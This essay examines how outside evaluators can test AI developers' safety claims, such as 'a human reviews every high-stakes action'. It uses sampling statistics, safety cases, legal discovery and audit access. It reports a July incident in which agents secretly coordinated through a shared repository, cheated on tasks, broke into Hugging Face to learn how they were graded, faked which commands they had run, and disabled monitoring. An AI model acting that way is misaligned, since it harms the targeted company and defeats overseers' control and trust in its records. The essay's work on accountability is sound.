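Suppose a developer uses AI agents to run its own computer systems and claims that "a human reviews every high-stakes action". The agents take 10,000 such actions a month, including deleting databases and changing who has access to them. Uber made a similar claim about permanent deactivations for fraud.

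Evaluators often look for problems, and if they find none, the developer's claim stands. If the developer had the burden of proof, the claim would fail unless the developer supported it. The developer would first have to define its terms. To claim that a human reviews high-stakes actions, for example, it would have to list those actions in writing and define "reviews" as meaningful human involvement before each one happens. OpenAI has recommended that evaluation reports state which claim a test was designed to support, which is a useful start.

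The hardest part to prove is that a person reviewed every action. Suppose an evaluator checks 300 of the month's 10,000 actions at random and finds that all of them were reviewed. If 1% of the actions had gone unreviewed, there would be only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that a sample of this size included none of them. She can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but a rate just under that would still mean almost 100 unreviewed actions a month. To prove that every action was reviewed, the developer would have to match all 10,000 to reviews, or build a system in which agents can't act without approval and show that they can't bypass the approval step.

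A developer can present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, and a known weakness is that the people who write them want them to succeed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people responsible already assumed the Nimrod was safe.

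Clymer and colleagues proposed in *Safety Cases* (2024) that reviewers of AI systems should also read a "risk case" against the system, much as a court hears both sides. Someone writing a risk case against the human-review claim might look for dangerous actions missing from the developer's list, or for reviewers who approve 60 requests an hour. Transluce will see some of OpenAI's safety case documentation during its pilot, although its main task is to assess the company's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception.

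### When the developer withholds evidence

The Bologna judge held it against Deliveroo that the company never explained how it calculated its scores. Evaluators can't rule against a developer, but they can publish what they asked for and what the developer refused to provide. Transluce plans to do this, and to explain how any refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has secured the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work publicly.

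A refusal to release records is weaker evidence against a claim if developers with nothing to hide would often refuse too. Suppose the human-review claim has a 50% chance of being true. If 20% of developers with complete review records would refuse to release them, and 70% of those with gaps would, a refusal lowers that chance to 22%. If the refusal rates were 90% and 95% instead, it would lower the chance only to 49%.

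Evaluators should ask for information that an honest developer has little reason to withhold, such as monthly totals of high-stakes actions, approvals and refusals. Developers may have good reasons to keep source code and training methods from competitors, but those reasons hardly apply to these totals. It would also help to ask every developer the same questions, because a refusal to answer means more when competitors have answered.

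A government can subpoena evidence from an AI company. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during the July test. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

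No court has tested these allegations, and the two figures may reflect different definitions of losing control. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The attack didn't trigger the reporting duty in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) explains that the law defines reportable incidents narrowly.

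If the suit reaches discovery, the state's lawyers could demand the incident records and question OpenAI's engineers under oath. They could also cite section 412 of California's Evidence Code, under which a court should distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence. The public might still learn little if the court seals the records or the parties settle.

### Experts who have to keep secrets

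OpenAI's arrangements with outside evaluators resemble the protective orders in American lawsuits. The main difference is who settles disputes.

| | METR's investigation | Transluce's pilot | Passengers' lawsuits against Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to examine | METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added | The two sides agreed on the scope, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access | The plaintiffs, within limits that a judge sets |
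| Time | Six days on site | Six weeks | Years |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models | The protective order |
| Who settles disputes | The two sides negotiate | OpenAI's executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | A judge |

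The restriction on what Transluce can tell the public about internal-only models could hide important results. The model that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face was internal-only, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another such model, it could tell the board committee, which will receive its full report, but not the public.

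Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal Slack messages. Apollo Research needs to involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. An evaluator checking the human-review claim would want to choose reviewers at random, because the developer could otherwise pick its most careful ones.

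### How much access does an evaluator need?

Evaluators distinguish between black-box access, which covers only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box access, which includes its internal calculations. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that evaluators need more than black-box access. They also need what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, source code, documentation and logs.

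*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access for evaluators. The highest would give them more than 20 working days and could include white-box access. Researchers had found white-box access useful for uncovering harmful behaviour in open models, but at the time no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed one.

Goyal and colleagues tested how far data and computing power can make up for limited access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. They gave the probes three tasks:

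- To estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, the probes benefited more from extra data and computing power than from deeper access.
- To detect whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a query or swapped in its answer to a different one, the probes depended mainly on access to the model's internals.
- To detect lies by four language models, the probes needed access to one particular layer of the model, while more data and computing power helped modestly.

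The second result is the most relevant to evaluators who depend on a developer for evidence. They may be able to make up for limited access with more queries if they can trust the developer's answers, but they need to inspect the model's internals if the developer might be substituting answers. The result comes from 1,500 small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so it may not hold for a large commercial model.

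Access to a model's internals would do little to test the human-review claim, which is mostly about what the developer's employees do. To test it, an evaluator needs logs, staff interviews and the software that handles approvals. The expert in the Houston teachers' case had a similar problem, as he saw some of the code but still couldn't reproduce the scores. Before negotiating for access, an evaluator should therefore work out which records could prove a claim false.

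### Reading the records as well as the scores

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine records of the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, joined them under contract. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

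The researchers started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps, and they eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software repository. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was graded.

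METR also checked whether the transcripts were complete. The researchers chose 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many of the transcripts had small gaps.

An evaluator could test the human-review claim in the same way, by taking 100 changes from the affected systems' own records and looking for the matching approvals. Starting from the list of approvals would miss any changes that were never submitted for review. If agents made 10,400 high-stakes changes and 400 bypassed the approval system, that system's records could contain only the other 10,000, all properly reviewed. The evaluator could also plant requests that a careful reviewer should refuse.

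The July records also show what a test can miss. Apollo Research assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Its *Scheming research* dates the system card, OpenAI's published report on the model's abilities and risks, to 9 July. That same week, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of those involved in the attack. Apollo's tests weren't necessarily wrong. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the July test, and few testers would have thought to give a model a message board shared with a thousand other agents.

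METR's investigation had serious limits. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated after the attack, and they had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its own investigation. They also had to delegate much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they couldn't rule out that these agents had misled them.

The records were not fully reliable. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it might have missed subtler ones. According to Boone, California's complaint also mentions OpenAI's report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. To support the human-review claim, the developer would therefore have to keep its approval records where the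 agents can't change them.

Records of ordinary work are especially useful because a model has less reason to think it is being tested. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors during internal use. A model that suspects it is always being monitored might still behave differently, but it would have to do so throughout its everyday work.

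### Letting affected people pool their records

British drivers could pool their files because data protection law gave them a right to their own data. The same right might help someone whose account an AI agent had closed, but it covers only personal data, so it wouldn't help a company whose servers an agent had broken into.

Developers could give business customers a similar right by contract. Suppose the developer in the example also sells its agents and makes its customers the same claim about human review. For each high-stakes action, a customer would receive a record of what the agent did, when it asked for approval and when a reviewer gave it. If 40 customers pooled 8,000 records, they might find that 1,200 approvals took less than two seconds and that nearly all of these came between midnight and 6 am. A customer with only its own 200 records would see about 30 fast approvals and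 might blame a few careless reviewers. The pooled records would suggest that the night shift was approving requests without reading them.

Like the drivers' files, these records might not be representative. Some of the riskiest agents also have no customers, because the developer uses them only internally. This was true of the July agents, but Hugging Face, the company they attacked, had its own records. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until after Hugging Face told it about the attack. METR later relied partly on Hugging Face's timeline for technical details.

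### Objections to borrowing from the courts

Evaluators should estimate how likely a claim is to be true rather than try to win, as lawyers do. Whoever writes a risk case may exaggerate every weakness, and the developer may play them all down. One solution is to have both sides look for evidence, and have a neutral reviewer estimate the probability that the claim is true and explain which evidence changed the estimate. The Vienna court took a similar approach in the credit-scoring case when it appointed its own expert.

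Evaluators who cooperate with developers can also be biased. METR acknowledged, with unusual candor, that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, although it stood by its conclusions. That influence is a good reason to have some evaluators who don't need the developer to invite them back.

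A harder objection is that liability discourages companies from keeping records and being candid. OpenAI cooperated with METR, which reported in August that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face. California's complaint included the same figure less than three months later. Lawyers for another developer might reasonably advise it to investigate less or write less down.

Holding missing evidence against a company doesn't solve this if the company was free not to keep it. Developers would need a duty to keep certain records, with a penalty for not having them. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies systematically log cases of agents misbehaving, and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings.

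Lawmakers could also encourage candour by waiving some penalties for AI developers who report a near miss within a few days, while keeping the underlying logs available to courts. American aviation regulators already waive some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

Developers may also need time to fix a problem before the public hears about it. This is one of the principles OpenAI has proposed for outside assessments, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but without a fixed deadline it could become a way to suppress bad news.

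Courts and regulators often act years after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. But a legal procedure can also apply in advance, for example if a developer has to prove its claim about human review before giving agents access to important systems. California's suit asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices as well as pay penalties. Outside investigations can be quick. METR published its report 44 days after the last events it covered.

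These procedures don't help much with a harm that must never happen even once. If agents take 10,000 actions without causing a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. For such harms, a developer would need evidence about how the system would behave in conditions that haven't yet occurred, and operating records can't provide that evidence.

A driver can contest the decision to close her account, but a general-purpose model does millions of different things and often makes no single decision that someone could challenge. The unions in Bologna avoided this problem by contesting a rule instead of its effect on a particular courier. Evaluators could likewise contest a specific claim about how a developer uses its model.

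This works well for the human-review claim, because each action either has a matching approval or doesn't. It works less well for a claim such as "the model doesn't deceive its users", since logs don't label deceptive answers. Goyal and colleagues found that probes could help identify lies, but deeper access to the model didn't always improve the results on kinds of lies that the probes hadn't been trained on.
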